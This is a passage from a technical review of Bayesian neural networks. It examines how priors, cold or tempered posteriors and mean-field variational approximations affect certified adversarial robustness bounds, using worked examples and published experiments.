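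Blaas and Roberts suggest that a smaller variance might shrink the margin along with the Lipschitz constant. This is plausible because, in a ReLU network without offsets, halving every weight in all four matrices divides all the class scores by 16. The margin and the Lipschitz constant both fall by the same factor, so $m/2L$ and the network's decisions stay the same. Blaas and Roberts doubt this explanation because the loss on attacked images mostly fell as the prior tightened. But shrinking all the scores towards zero lowers any loss above 2.3, even if the decision stays wrong. The lowest loss in their results is 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the loss when a network gives all ten classes equal probability.

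The study measured attack success and accuracy, and Blaas and Roberts call for tests with exact verification methods. Attack success doesn't measure how loose a bound is. If a tighter prior narrows the fitted weight distribution, it also narrows the boxes, so it might raise a certified bound without improving resistance to attack.

### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

Priors can differ in shape as well as width. Fortuin and colleagues found that ordinary training gives fully connected networks weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are more common. In convolutional networks, they found that neighbouring weights within a filter are correlated. Building these patterns into the prior improved predictive performance on several image data sets, although Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that the prior family matters little under scalable inference.

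Izmailov and colleagues tried two heavy-tailed priors, the Laplace and the Student-t, and neither repaired the loss of accuracy on changed inputs. On foggy or brightened MNIST images, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. This is expected from the argument about dead pixels, because a weight that the training data don't constrain keeps whatever prior it had.

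None of these studies computed certificates, but a simple calculation suggests that a heavy-tailed prior would weaken them if the posterior kept its tails. For 1,000 unconstrained weights, a box extending 4 standard deviations either side of zero contains 94 per cent of the probability mass for a Gaussian prior, but only 3 per cent for a Laplace prior with the same variance. To contain 94 per cent of the Laplace prior, the box would have to extend nearly 7 standard deviations either side.

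A Gaussian mean-field posterior does not keep the heavy tails of a Laplace prior. If the data do not constrain a weight, the best-fitting Gaussian has 0.89 times the prior's standard deviation. The weight boxes could then be slightly narrower than under a Gaussian prior of the same variance. So switching from a Gaussian to a Laplace prior could lower a certificate computed from the exact posterior and raise one computed from the mean-field approximation.

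MFVI discards correlations between weights, and an inference method that keeps them can't use the simple product formula for the probability of a box. Correlations can also affect true robustness. If every pixel can change by a fixed amount, the worst shift in a filter's output depends on the sum of its absolute weights. Correlations don't change the average of that sum under the prior if each weight's own distribution stays the same, but they do change how much the sum varies between networks, and therefore the share of networks that fall within a safety limit.

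### Priors chosen for the functions they produce

A designer who knows roughly how fast an output should change can express this with a Gaussian process. For the common squared-exponential kernel with a standard deviation of 1 and a length-scale of 0.5, the slope of a function drawn from the process has a standard deviation of $1/0.5 = 2$ at any point. The designer then looks for a prior over the network's weights that produces similar functions.

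Tran and colleagues did this by adjusting the weight prior until samples from the network resembled samples from the Gaussian process. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, added proven error bounds. Their method tracks the distribution of a network's outputs at a chosen list of inputs:

1. It starts with the values entering the first hidden layer, which are Gaussian because the weights are Gaussian.
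2. It replaces this distribution with a finite grid of points, each with a probability, and bounds the error.
3. It passes every point through the activation function and the next layer. The random weights turn each point into a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture of Gaussians.
4. It merges similar components to keep the mixture small, adds the resulting error to the bound, and repeats the process for the next layer.

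The method measures error by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that outputs from one distribution must move to match the other. The total bound is differentiable almost everywhere with respect to the weight variances, so gradient descent can adjust each variance to bring the network closer to the target.

For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and a target length-scale of 0.5, the default prior's distance from the Gaussian process was 1.23 times the typical size of the outputs. The method of Tran and colleagues reduced this to 0.53, and the new method reduced it to 0.47. On several standard regression problems, the tuned prior also gave more accurate predictions and better uncertainty estimates than the default.

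These distances are estimates from samples, and the proven bounds are much looser. For a trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 units, the estimated error of the mixture was 0.001, but the proven bound was 0.45. When tuning the priors, Adams and colleagues gave the proven error term a weight of 0.01 and the distance between the mixture and the target 0.99. The improvement therefore comes more from a good approximation than from the proof.

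The study measured predictive error and distance to the target prior. Its bounds cover a finite list of inputs, and Adams and colleagues note that adversarial robustness may require approximations valid over whole regions. A proven distance could still support a guarantee at individual inputs. If two output distributions lie within a distance $d$, we can pair their outputs so that they differ by more than $t$ with probability at most $d^2/t^2$, which is 0.04 for $d = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$. So if a Gaussian process stays at least 0.5 inside the safe set with probability 0.99 at some input, the network is safe there with probability at least 0.95. With $d = 0.45$, the same calculation would guarantee a probability of only 0.18.

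### Changing the likelihood instead

The clearest improvement in certified robustness came from changing the likelihood. Wicker and colleagues replaced the usual probability of the correct label with a weighted sum of two terms, one for the image itself and one for the worst image nearby:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, s_y\big(f^w(x)\big) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \eta} s_y\big(f^w(x')\big).$$

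Here $s_y$ is the softmax probability of class $y$, and $\eta$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. They call this the robust likelihood. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so training uses a lower bound from interval propagation. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.25.

For example, one network might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a training image but only 0.1 on the worst image nearby, while another gives 0.8 and 0.7. The standard likelihood is higher for the first network (0.9 against 0.8), but the robust likelihood is higher for the second (0.725 against 0.3). Over ten such images, the standard likelihood favours the first network by about 3 to 1, while the robust likelihood favours the second by about 6,800 to 1.

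A preference for robust weights counts once for every training image if it is in the likelihood, but only once in total if it is in the prior.

Wicker and colleagues measured certified bounds as well as attack success and accuracy. They used five inference methods to train MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, then calculated the share of test images for which they could prove a correct decision under pixel changes of up to 0.1. With the standard likelihood, this certified share was zero for every method. Training on images produced by PGD raised accuracy under that attack to about 80 per cent, but the certified share stayed at zero. With the interval-based robust likelihood, the certified share reached 75 per cent. The best certified shares on the other datasets were 73 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 1/255.

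They also computed certified radii with tighter linear bounds, to check that the gain did not come merely from training and testing with the same interval method. A certified radius is the largest pixel change for which a tool can prove the decision safe. The robust likelihood roughly doubled the average radius. All these certificates apply to the average of a fixed list of sampled networks, so they avoid the loose bounds that come from using weight boxes.

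The robust likelihood makes it harder to interpret the posterior as a belief. It uses the worst nearby image separately for each class, so the values for different classes need not sum to one. If two classes both have probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 around an image, each minimum is 0.3 and they sum to 0.6. The function is closer to a training loss that penalises fragile weights than to a model of how labels arise, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as a well-defined probability. This matters if the posterior is supposed to describe an unknown part of the world, but does no harm when the network is the deployed system.

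The inference methods in these experiments are hard to compare because their priors differed. Wicker and colleagues started from the variance given by a standard rule for initialising networks, which they considered too small for good uncertainty estimates. On MNIST they multiplied it by 10 for two variational methods, by 20 for Bayes by Backprop and by 500 for HMC. Any difference between HMC and the variational methods could therefore come from the inference or from a prior variance up to 50 times as large. The 75 per cent result came from SWAG, which uses no prior. Their supplement varies several features of the likelihood but does not vary the prior. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified share for Bayes by Backprop by about 50 percentage points.

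### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary only the prior and report certified bounds. Blaas and Roberts varied the prior but measured the effect of attacks. Wicker and colleagues certified their networks but changed the prior and the inference method together. The claim that the prior affects certificates in real networks therefore rests on the linear example, the mathematics of unconstrained weights and indirect measurements.

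The experiment would not be difficult for small networks. A researcher could fix the architecture, inference method and verification tool, train under a range of prior variances, and certify each posterior twice. The first certification would use a fixed list of samples and no weight boxes, to show how the prior changes the mean and the spread. The second would use boxes to certify the continuous distribution, and the gap between the two results would indicate how much looseness the boxes add. The study would also need to report clean accuracy, since a network that gives the same output for every input can have perfectly stable decisions.

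In Blaas and Roberts's MNIST results, clean accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between prior variances of 0.1 and 1, while the steepness of the trained network doubled. A designer comparing test accuracy would therefore see almost no difference between the two priors, even though their certificates could differ greatly.

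## Cold posteriors and certified confidence

After choosing a prior, a designer can change the weight distribution by setting a temperature. Many practitioners set it below 1 because it improves their networks' predictions. In the linear example, cooling to $T = 0.1$ raised $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.888 to 0.99999 without any new data. Whether the higher value is trustworthy depends on why cooling improves predictions.

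### Two ways to sharpen a posterior

A cold posterior sharpens the likelihood and the prior together, while a tempered posterior sharpens only the likelihood:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad p_{\text{temp}}(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

At $T = 0.1$, the cold and tempered posteriors both count every data point ten times. The cold posterior also raises the prior to the tenth power, which divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that a cold posterior with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is therefore the same distribution as a tempered one with prior variance $T\sigma^2$.

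Tempering and cooling differ most for weights that the data do not constrain, such as those on dead pixels. Tempering leaves these weights with their full prior spread, but cooling multiplies their standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. This difference affects a large part of some networks. In the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, most weights had a posterior spread close to that of the prior.

Variational methods usually temper by multiplying the KL term in their objective by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, which is equivalent to setting $T = \lambda$ in the second formula. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to 0.00001 in earlier papers. Some samplers had also been cold by accident, as in one 2016 paper where the temperature came from an implementation mistake.

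### The original finding

Wenzel and colleagues studied this habit. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB film reviews, both with a standard Gaussian prior. They sampled the posterior with a faster variant of HMC that estimates gradients from small batches of data and skips the accept-or-reject step.

On the images, predictions improved markedly below $T = 0.1$ and were still better at $T = 0.0001$ than at $T = 1$. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At $T = 1$, both Bayesian averages did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering the temperature improved both accuracy and calibration.

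If the prior and the likelihood are right and the inference is exact, $T = 1$ gives the best predictions on average. At least one of the three must therefore have been wrong. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on small networks with synthetic data generated from the prior, where it agreed with HMC and $T = 1$ was best. They also estimated how well infinitely many samples would predict at $T = 1$, and the gap remained. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough and that the prior was a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

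### A poor prior

When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from the standard Gaussian prior, each network assigned most CIFAR-10 images to only a few classes, which doesn't match what people believe about photographs before seeing the labels. Larger networks also needed lower temperatures, which is consistent with a bad prior doing more harm when there are more weights.

Changing the prior's variance did not remove the benefit of cooling, which improved predictions at every variance tested. For a Gaussian prior, cooling means narrowing the prior and counting the data several times. Since narrowing alone was not enough, the repeated counting must have contributed.

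Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the role of the prior by varying the amount of training data, since a bad prior should do more harm when there are fewer images to outweigh it. They trained on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and kept the number of gradient updates the same. Cooling gave no benefit on the full data set, but it did help on the subsets, and it helped more as they got smaller.

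Noci and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy problem with two clusters of points that a straight line separates best. The network could represent that line, but at $T = 1$ its averaged decision boundary was more complicated than at $T = 0.01$. This suggests that the standard prior gives too much weight to complicated functions, but they could not rule out sampling errors that their diagnostics missed.

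Evidence is mixed on whether better priors reduce the benefit of cooling. Heavy-tailed priors reduced it in the sampling experiments of Fortuin and colleagues, but correlated priors on convolutional filters increased it while improving a ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10. The size of the benefit is therefore not a reliable measure of how bad a prior is.

### Curated labels

Aitchison blames the likelihood. The makers of image data sets discard ambiguous pictures, and the usual likelihood ignores this. In his model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability of a unanimous label $y$ is then

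$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which is a tempered likelihood with $T = 1/S$. Suppose one network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5. Agreement among three people favours it by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, and agreement among ten by about 58.

The match is inexact because a full treatment would also have to include the discarded images, which are usually unavailable. In simulations, Aitchison found that the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$.

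Aitchison also tested the idea on real data from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images each labelled by about 50 volunteers. He compared a random selection with one limited to the images on which volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about 3 on the curated images but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. In another test, he replaced the single label on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels. Cooling then helped far less, partly, as he acknowledges, because 50 labels already make the likelihood about 50 times as strong. Adding random errors to the labels first removed and then reversed the benefit of cooling.

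Noci and colleagues found two problems with explaining the cold posterior effect by curation. First, SVHN and CIFAR-10 are both curated, yet neither full data set showed the effect without data augmentation. Second, when they simulated curation, using trained networks as labellers, the effect appeared only if they curated the test images too. In that case, the low temperature suits a test set of easy images. Nobody removes the ambiguous images from those a car's camera records, so confidence that is right for the test set may be too high on the road.

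The argument for cooling here is sound only when the labels are cleaner than the model assumes. With Gaussian noise, tempering at $T = 0.1$ is the same as dividing the assumed noise variance by ten. The linear example has this mismatch, because its targets contain no noise but its model assumes a variance of 1. An engineer who knew that could justify a higher $P_{\text{safe}}$, but it would be clearer to put the correct noise variance in the likelihood, where others can check it.

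### Data augmentation

Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without augmentation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, for which lower is better. The two normalisation methods rescale values inside the network in different ways.

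| Training | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Augmented, filter response normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Not augmented, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Not augmented, filter response normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

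Cooling improved results when the training data were augmented but worsened them otherwise. Their HMC study was consistent with this. On the film reviews, which involve no augmentation, they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the HMC average at $T = 1$ beat an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. That run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, so few people will repeat it.

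Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. One reason to suspect augmentation is that the usual procedure does not define a valid likelihood, because in effect it averages the log-probability of the label over the altered copies of each input. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, averaging the logs gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.67$ for "cat" and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.22$ for "not cat", which sum to 0.89 instead of 1.

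Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, fixed this by averaging the probabilities, or the raw scores, over the copies before taking the logarithm. In the example, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. They could compute this likelihood exactly when they used a small fixed set of alterations. Cooling still helped, so the invalid likelihood cannot be the whole explanation. They also reject the common idea that augmentation simply supplies more data, because a person labels the original image only once and the copies' labels are therefore not independent.

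In another account, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue that augmentation softens the likelihood, so the model treats clean labels as noisier than they are, and that cooling undoes this. Their account would fit both the table and the fact that the effect persists under a valid likelihood.

### Underfitting and confident priors

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that cooling works because the ordinary posterior underfits. A short calculation shows the connection. Write $\beta = 1/T$ and $\ell(w) = \log p(D \mid w)$. Under the tempered posterior,

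$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell(w)] = \mathrm{Var}_\beta[\ell(w)] \ge 0.$$

Lowering the temperature therefore either improves the sampled networks' average fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged. If test performance improves too, the networks at $T = 1$ could have fit the training data better without overfitting. But underfitting can be caused by a prior that is too tight, a likelihood with too high a noise level, or a posterior approximation that is too wide, so the designer cannot tell from this result alone which of them to repair.

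Marek and colleagues asked, also in 2024, whether a prior that favours confident predictions could replace cooling, and reported that one such prior nearly matched a cold posterior's performance. Aitchison's formulas show why this is plausible. For one training image, the tempered likelihood splits into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, w)^{S} = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^{S}}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x, w)^{S}} \times \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, w)^{S}.$$

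The sum on the right does not involve the observed label, so a designer could move it into the prior. It is large when the network is confident in any class. With two classes and $S = 3$, it is 0.73 for the network that gave "cat" 0.9 and 0.28 for the one that gave 0.6. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the total preference of 3.4 for the more confident network.

Moving the factor into the prior makes explicit the assumption that the training images are unambiguous. If the resulting weight distribution is the same, the verification tool would compute the same bound from a confident prior as from a cooled posterior. The bound would be no better justified unless someone had checked the assumption.

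### Comparing priors, inference methods and temperatures

Cheng and colleagues compared seven inference methods that practitioners have the computing power to run. They combined each method with four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and varied the temperature from 1 to one ten-millionth, applying it to the whole posterior, not just the likelihood. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation because it is a known cause of the cold posterior effect. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured accuracy, log-likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

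The prior family made little difference. Within each inference method, the curves for the four priors largely overlapped, even though a Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than a Gaussian. The curves separated most clearly for one of the particle methods on Fashion-MNIST, but that gap was still much smaller than the differences between inference methods.

| Inference method | Response to cooling | Predictive performance |
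|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON, a newer way to fit MFVI | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | Varied | Good log-likelihood, poor calibration |
| Two particle methods with repulsion between weights | Little change | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| The same two with repulsion between outputs | Slight sensitivity | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

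The MFVI methods benefited strongly from cooling without any augmentation, so augmentation is not necessary for the effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian approximations may be responsible, because MFVI can make predictions too uncertain. They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, and only then working on simple prior families.

The researchers do not conclude that priors are unimportant. They fixed each prior's hyperparameters, so the study compares the priors' shapes but provides little evidence about their widths. It also leaves out priors designed for a particular architecture or set of functions. The tuning budget was small, and the researchers selected training settings by validation accuracy, which can favour good classification over good uncertainty estimates. This seems to have happened with the Laplace approximation, whose uncertainty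 scores show spikes that they attribute to tuning on accuracy.

### Cooling an agent that has to explore

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for cold posteriors, because an overconfident agent may never try the best action. In deep Q-learning, a network predicts the total future reward of each action. A Bayesian version keeps a posterior over the network's weights and can explore by acting on a random draw from it. Artificially low uncertainty should therefore reduce exploration and hurt performance.

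In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested five temperatures from 0 to 1 on four simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds for each. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game for which the researchers had tuned the other settings at $T = 1$. Networks trained to the peak of the posterior also had an advantage on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

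Both the prior and the likelihood looked wrong. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace prior improved performance. A prior learned from other tasks did better still. The shape of the prior therefore mattered here, unlike in the results of Cheng and colleagues. The usual likelihood assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian, but statistical tests often rejected this assumption. High scores at $T = 0$ also show that an agent can perform well when its posterior has almost no uncertainty, so good performance is weak evidence that the remaining uncertainty is accurate.

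### The zero-temperature limit of $P_{\text{safe}}$

None of these experiments measured a certified bound. The effect of temperature on certificates therefore has to be derived here from the definitions. For any two weight vectors, cooling raises the ratio of their posterior densities to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T(w_1 \mid D)}{p_T(w_2 \mid D)} = \left(\frac{p(w_1 \mid D)}{p(w_2 \mid D)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

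A tenfold ratio becomes $10^{10}$ at $T = 0.1$ and $10^{100}$ at $T = 0.01$. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability gathers around the weight vector $\hat w$ with the highest density. If there is only one such vector and it does not lie exactly on the boundary of the safe set $H$, then

$$\lim_{T \to 0} P_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat w \text{ is safe},\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat w \text{ is unsafe}. \end{cases}$$

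In the limit, the averaged prediction becomes the prediction of the single network $\hat w$. Copies of $\hat w$ with reordered hidden units do not change this, since they all compute the same function. Close to the limit, a certificate shows whether $\hat w$ meets the specification, as a tool for ordinary networks would, but expresses the result as a probability.

The most probable network may not be representative of the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two well-separated, Gaussian-shaped regions, one safe and one unsafe. The safe region's peak is ten times as high as the other's, but it has only 1/90 of the volume, so it holds 10 per cent of the probability. Cooling to temperature $T$ raises the ratio of the peaks to the power $1/T$ and shrinks both volumes by the same factor. The probability of the safe region, $P_{\text{safe}}$, is therefore 0.1 at $T = 1$, 0.53 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.99999999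 at $T = 0.1$. In a network with 1,000 weights, the safe region would have 1/90 of the volume if it were only 0.45 per cent narrower in each direction.

Cooling can also move the distribution to a region where the original posterior had almost no probability. If the data constrained none of the toy image network's 79,510 weights, a draw from the standard Gaussian would have a length of about 282. At $T = 0.0001$, the length would be about 2.8.

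Tempering sharpens only the likelihood, so as the temperature approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the weights that fit the data best, and the prior still spreads probability among them. At the orthogonal input in the linear example, the exact tempered posterior gives $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.383$ at every temperature, because the data do not constrain the output there. MFVI loses this protection against overconfidence. With 1,000 weights, tempering it at $T = 0.001$ raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ at that input to 0.90.

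A practical sampler may not reach the theoretical limit either, because separate runs at $T = 0$ can stop at different local peaks. If 7 of 10 networks from such runs are safe, the tool will report 0.7, but that number reflects variation between training runs, not the posterior probability of safety.

### Why cooling makes certificates easier to prove

Cooling a Gaussian approximation multiplies every standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. A box of 4 standard deviations then holds the same probability but is narrower, so interval propagation gives tighter bounds. The certified value can therefore rise much faster than the true $P_{\text{safe}}$.

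In the linear example with 1,000 weights, a box around the MFVI mean let the output at $x$ move by up to 126, and the tool could certify practically nothing. At $T = 0.00001$ the output can move by only 0.40. The mean output is 0.41 above the lower safety limit, so every weight vector in the box is safe and the certified bound rises to 0.94. The same box is also safe at an orthogonal input whose entries all have size $1/\sqrt{1000}$. That input would therefore get a certificate of 0.94 too, although its $P_{\text{safe}}$ under the exact posterior is 0.383.

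### Choosing the temperature on validation data

Practitioners usually pick the temperature that gives the best score on held-out data. If the score is accuracy, this choice does not justify a certified probability. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability in the averaged prediction, while $P_{\text{safe}}$ depends on how many individual networks stay safe across a region. In the linear example, cooling leaves the mean output unchanged, so the error of the mean prediction on any validation set is the same at every temperature, even though $P_{\text{safe}}$ at $x$ ranges from 0.888 to nearly 1.

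Log-likelihood is a better guide because it penalises confident mistakes. But it scores predictions at typical inputs, whereas a certificate concerns the worst input in a region that may contain nothing like the training data. It can also be insensitive to temperature. Van der Vaart and colleagues cite a proof by McLatchie and colleagues that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering does not affect predictive performance. Validation log-likelihood would then barely differ between temperatures that give very different certificates.

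Defenders of cooling can reply that there is no special reason to keep an approximate posterior at $T = 1$. In the linear example, MFVI's predictions at $x$ were too wide, and a lower temperature brought them into line with the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues tested this on regression data sets for which they could compute the exact answer. For inputs like the training data, temperatures below 1 gave the closest match under every measure they tried. This is a good argument for cooling, and it applies to certificates at familiar inputs.

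The case for a cold posterior is weaker for the inputs that often matter most to safety. On test sets unlike the training data, the best temperature was always higher and often above 1. It also depended on how the match was measured. An engineer who wants to justify a temperature this way needs a trustworthy reference posterior for the inputs in the specification, which for a large network may require a method as computationally demanding as HMC.

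Cooling can also make the system itself more robust. Izmailov and colleagues added random noise to MNIST test images and found that HMC at $T = 1$ lost accuracy much faster than ordinary training. Cooling to $T = 0.001$ closed the gap, which no change in the prior's scale had done at $T = 1$. If the deployed software draws its weights from the cooled distribution, a certificate for that distribution is valid and may reflect a real gain in robustness.

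The case is different when the network represents something unknown, such as a vehicle's physics. At $T = 1$, with the right prior and likelihood, 90 per cent of systems with a posterior safety probability of 0.9 are safe. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.1$ makes 1,000 measurements count as 10,000. The extra confidence is unjustified unless the original model understated how much each measurement reveals or the approximate posterior was too wide. Aitchison, who offers the most direct justification for tempering, also warns that if a network needs a very low temperature to perform well, the prior or the inference may be at fault and should be fixed first.

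## Errors from variational and sampling approximations

The verification tool receives a distribution $q(w)$ that only approximates the exact posterior, even with a sensible prior and no cooling. How much a certificate for $q$ implies about the exact posterior depends on how close the two are.

### What the divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much two distributions can disagree about any set of weights $H$:

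$$\big|q(H) - p(H \mid D)\big| \ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)}.$$

Suppose a tool proves that $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability of the safe weights, is at least 0.99 under $q$. If the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), the probabilities of safety under $q$ and the exact posterior differ by at most 0.01, so the exact posterior probability is at least 0.98. If every weight vector that $q$ can produce is safe, a sharper bound shows that the exact posterior probability of safety is at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees at least 0.99.

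Both limits are extremely strict for a large network. Suppose the exact posterior of the toy image classifier, with its 79,510 weights, were a product of independent Gaussians, and $q$ had the right means but made every standard deviation too large by a fraction $\delta$. The divergence would be about $79{,}510\,\delta^2$. An error of 1 per cent would give about 8 nats, and Pinsker's bound is already useless at 2 nats, where it guarantees only that the probabilities differ by at most 1. Reaching 0.0002 nats would require every standard deviation to be right to within 0.005 per cent.

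MFVI misses this target even in the linear example with two weights and $a = 1$, where the divergence is 0.59 nats, about 3,000 times too large. Pinsker's inequality then allows an error of up to 0.54 in $P_{\text{safe}}$. The actual errors were 0.12 at the familiar input and 0.40 at the orthogonal one. With 1,000 weights the divergence is 3.8 nats, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

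For neural networks, the divergence also includes differences that do not affect safety. Reordering the toy network's hidden units gives about $10^{158}$ copies of every region of high posterior density. If these copies are well separated and $q$ matches one of them perfectly, the divergence is the logarithm of their number, about 364 nats, even though $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly right. Treating reordered copies as the same network would remove this contribution, but the errors in the individual weights would remain.

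Nobody can normally measure the divergence anyway. The quantity that variational training minimises equals the divergence from the exact posterior minus $\log p(D)$. When it falls by 5 nats, so does the divergence, but calculating how much divergence remains requires the evidence $p(D)$, the integral that made exact inference impossible. The guarantee also requires the log-evidence to within a few ten-thousandths, while the log-likelihood of 60,000 training images is about −6,000 at an average loss of 0.1 nats per image.

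The divergence between a finite set of HMC samples and a continuous posterior is infinite, because the set puts all its probability on points that have zero probability under the posterior. Any guarantee for HMC therefore has to come from the statistics of sampling.

### Too narrow in weights, too wide in predictions

Since the size of the error is unknown, it would help to know its direction. MFVI minimises a divergence that heavily penalises $q$ for giving probability to weights the exact posterior rules out, but penalises it less for missing plausible weights. Statisticians have therefore long described MFVI as overconfident. Odgers and colleagues show that this is true of the weights but only partly true of the predictions.

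Their analysis concerns linear regression, where the exact posterior is a Gaussian with variances $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_P$ along its principal axes. Let $c_{jk}$ be the squared $j$th component of the unit vector along axis $k$, so that these numbers sum to 1 for each weight $j$. The variances of weight $j$ are then

$$\text{exact: } \sum_k c_{jk}\,\delta_k, \qquad\qquad \text{MFVI: } \Big(\sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\delta_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

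The exact variance of a single weight is a weighted arithmetic mean of the $\delta_k$, and the MFVI variance is the harmonic mean with the same coefficients. A harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so MFVI never overestimates this variance. But a harmonic mean is also never smaller than the smallest $\delta_k$, so along the narrowest axis of the exact posterior, MFVI is at least as wide as the exact posterior, and usually wider. If the prior has the same variance in every direction, this axis is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

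The ratio of the MFVI variance to the exact variance, taken along each principal axis, always averages 1. In the linear example with two weights, the ratio is 1.83 along the data and 0.17 at right angles to it. With 1,000 weights, it is 10.9 along the data and 0.99 in each of the other 999 directions. In high dimensions, slight overconfidence in many directions can therefore offset severe underconfidence in the one direction that the data cover.

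The main theorem of Odgers and colleagues is that, averaged over the training inputs, the predictive variance of MFVI is at least as large as the exact one. The size of the excess follows from the same algebra. Write $S$ and $\Sigma$ for the MFVI and exact covariance matrices, $1/a$ for the prior variance, $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance and $N$ for the number of training inputs. Because $\Sigma^{-1} = aI + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n x_n x_n^\top$ and $\mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}) = P$,

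$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(x_n^\top S x_n - x_n^\top \Sigma x_n\big) = \frac{a\sigma^2}{N}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The bracket on the right is the total variance that MFVI removes from the weights. So MFVI's overconfidence about weights and its underconfidence about familiar inputs are the same error.

Odgers and colleagues tested the setting of the linear example in 2 and 1,024 dimensions, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. The results followed the same pattern. In 1,024 dimensions, MFVI stayed almost as uncertain as the prior where the data lay, and its predictions there scored far worse than those from the single most probable weight vector, which include no uncertainty about the weights.

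The effect also appeared in a curve fit that used a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions. When the number of bumps rose from 16 to 1,024, the exact posterior looked much the same, but MFVI went from accurate to far too uncertain. Neural networks may well have the same problem, since researchers have found that the networks' training loss is sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest.

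If the mean prediction is safe, MFVI tends to give too low a $P_{\text{safe}}$ at familiar inputs and too high a value at unfamiliar ones, and a single specification can contain both. In the linear example with two weights, moving a distance $t$ from the familiar input in the orthogonal direction gives an exact output variance of $0.091 + t^2$, while MFVI gives $0.167(1 + t^2)$. MFVI therefore overestimates the variance up to $t = 0.30$ and underestimates it beyond that. At $t = 1$, its value is less than a third of the exact one. For an input region centred on a training image, MFVI's uncertainty estimate could be most misleading at the edge, where an adversary would look first.

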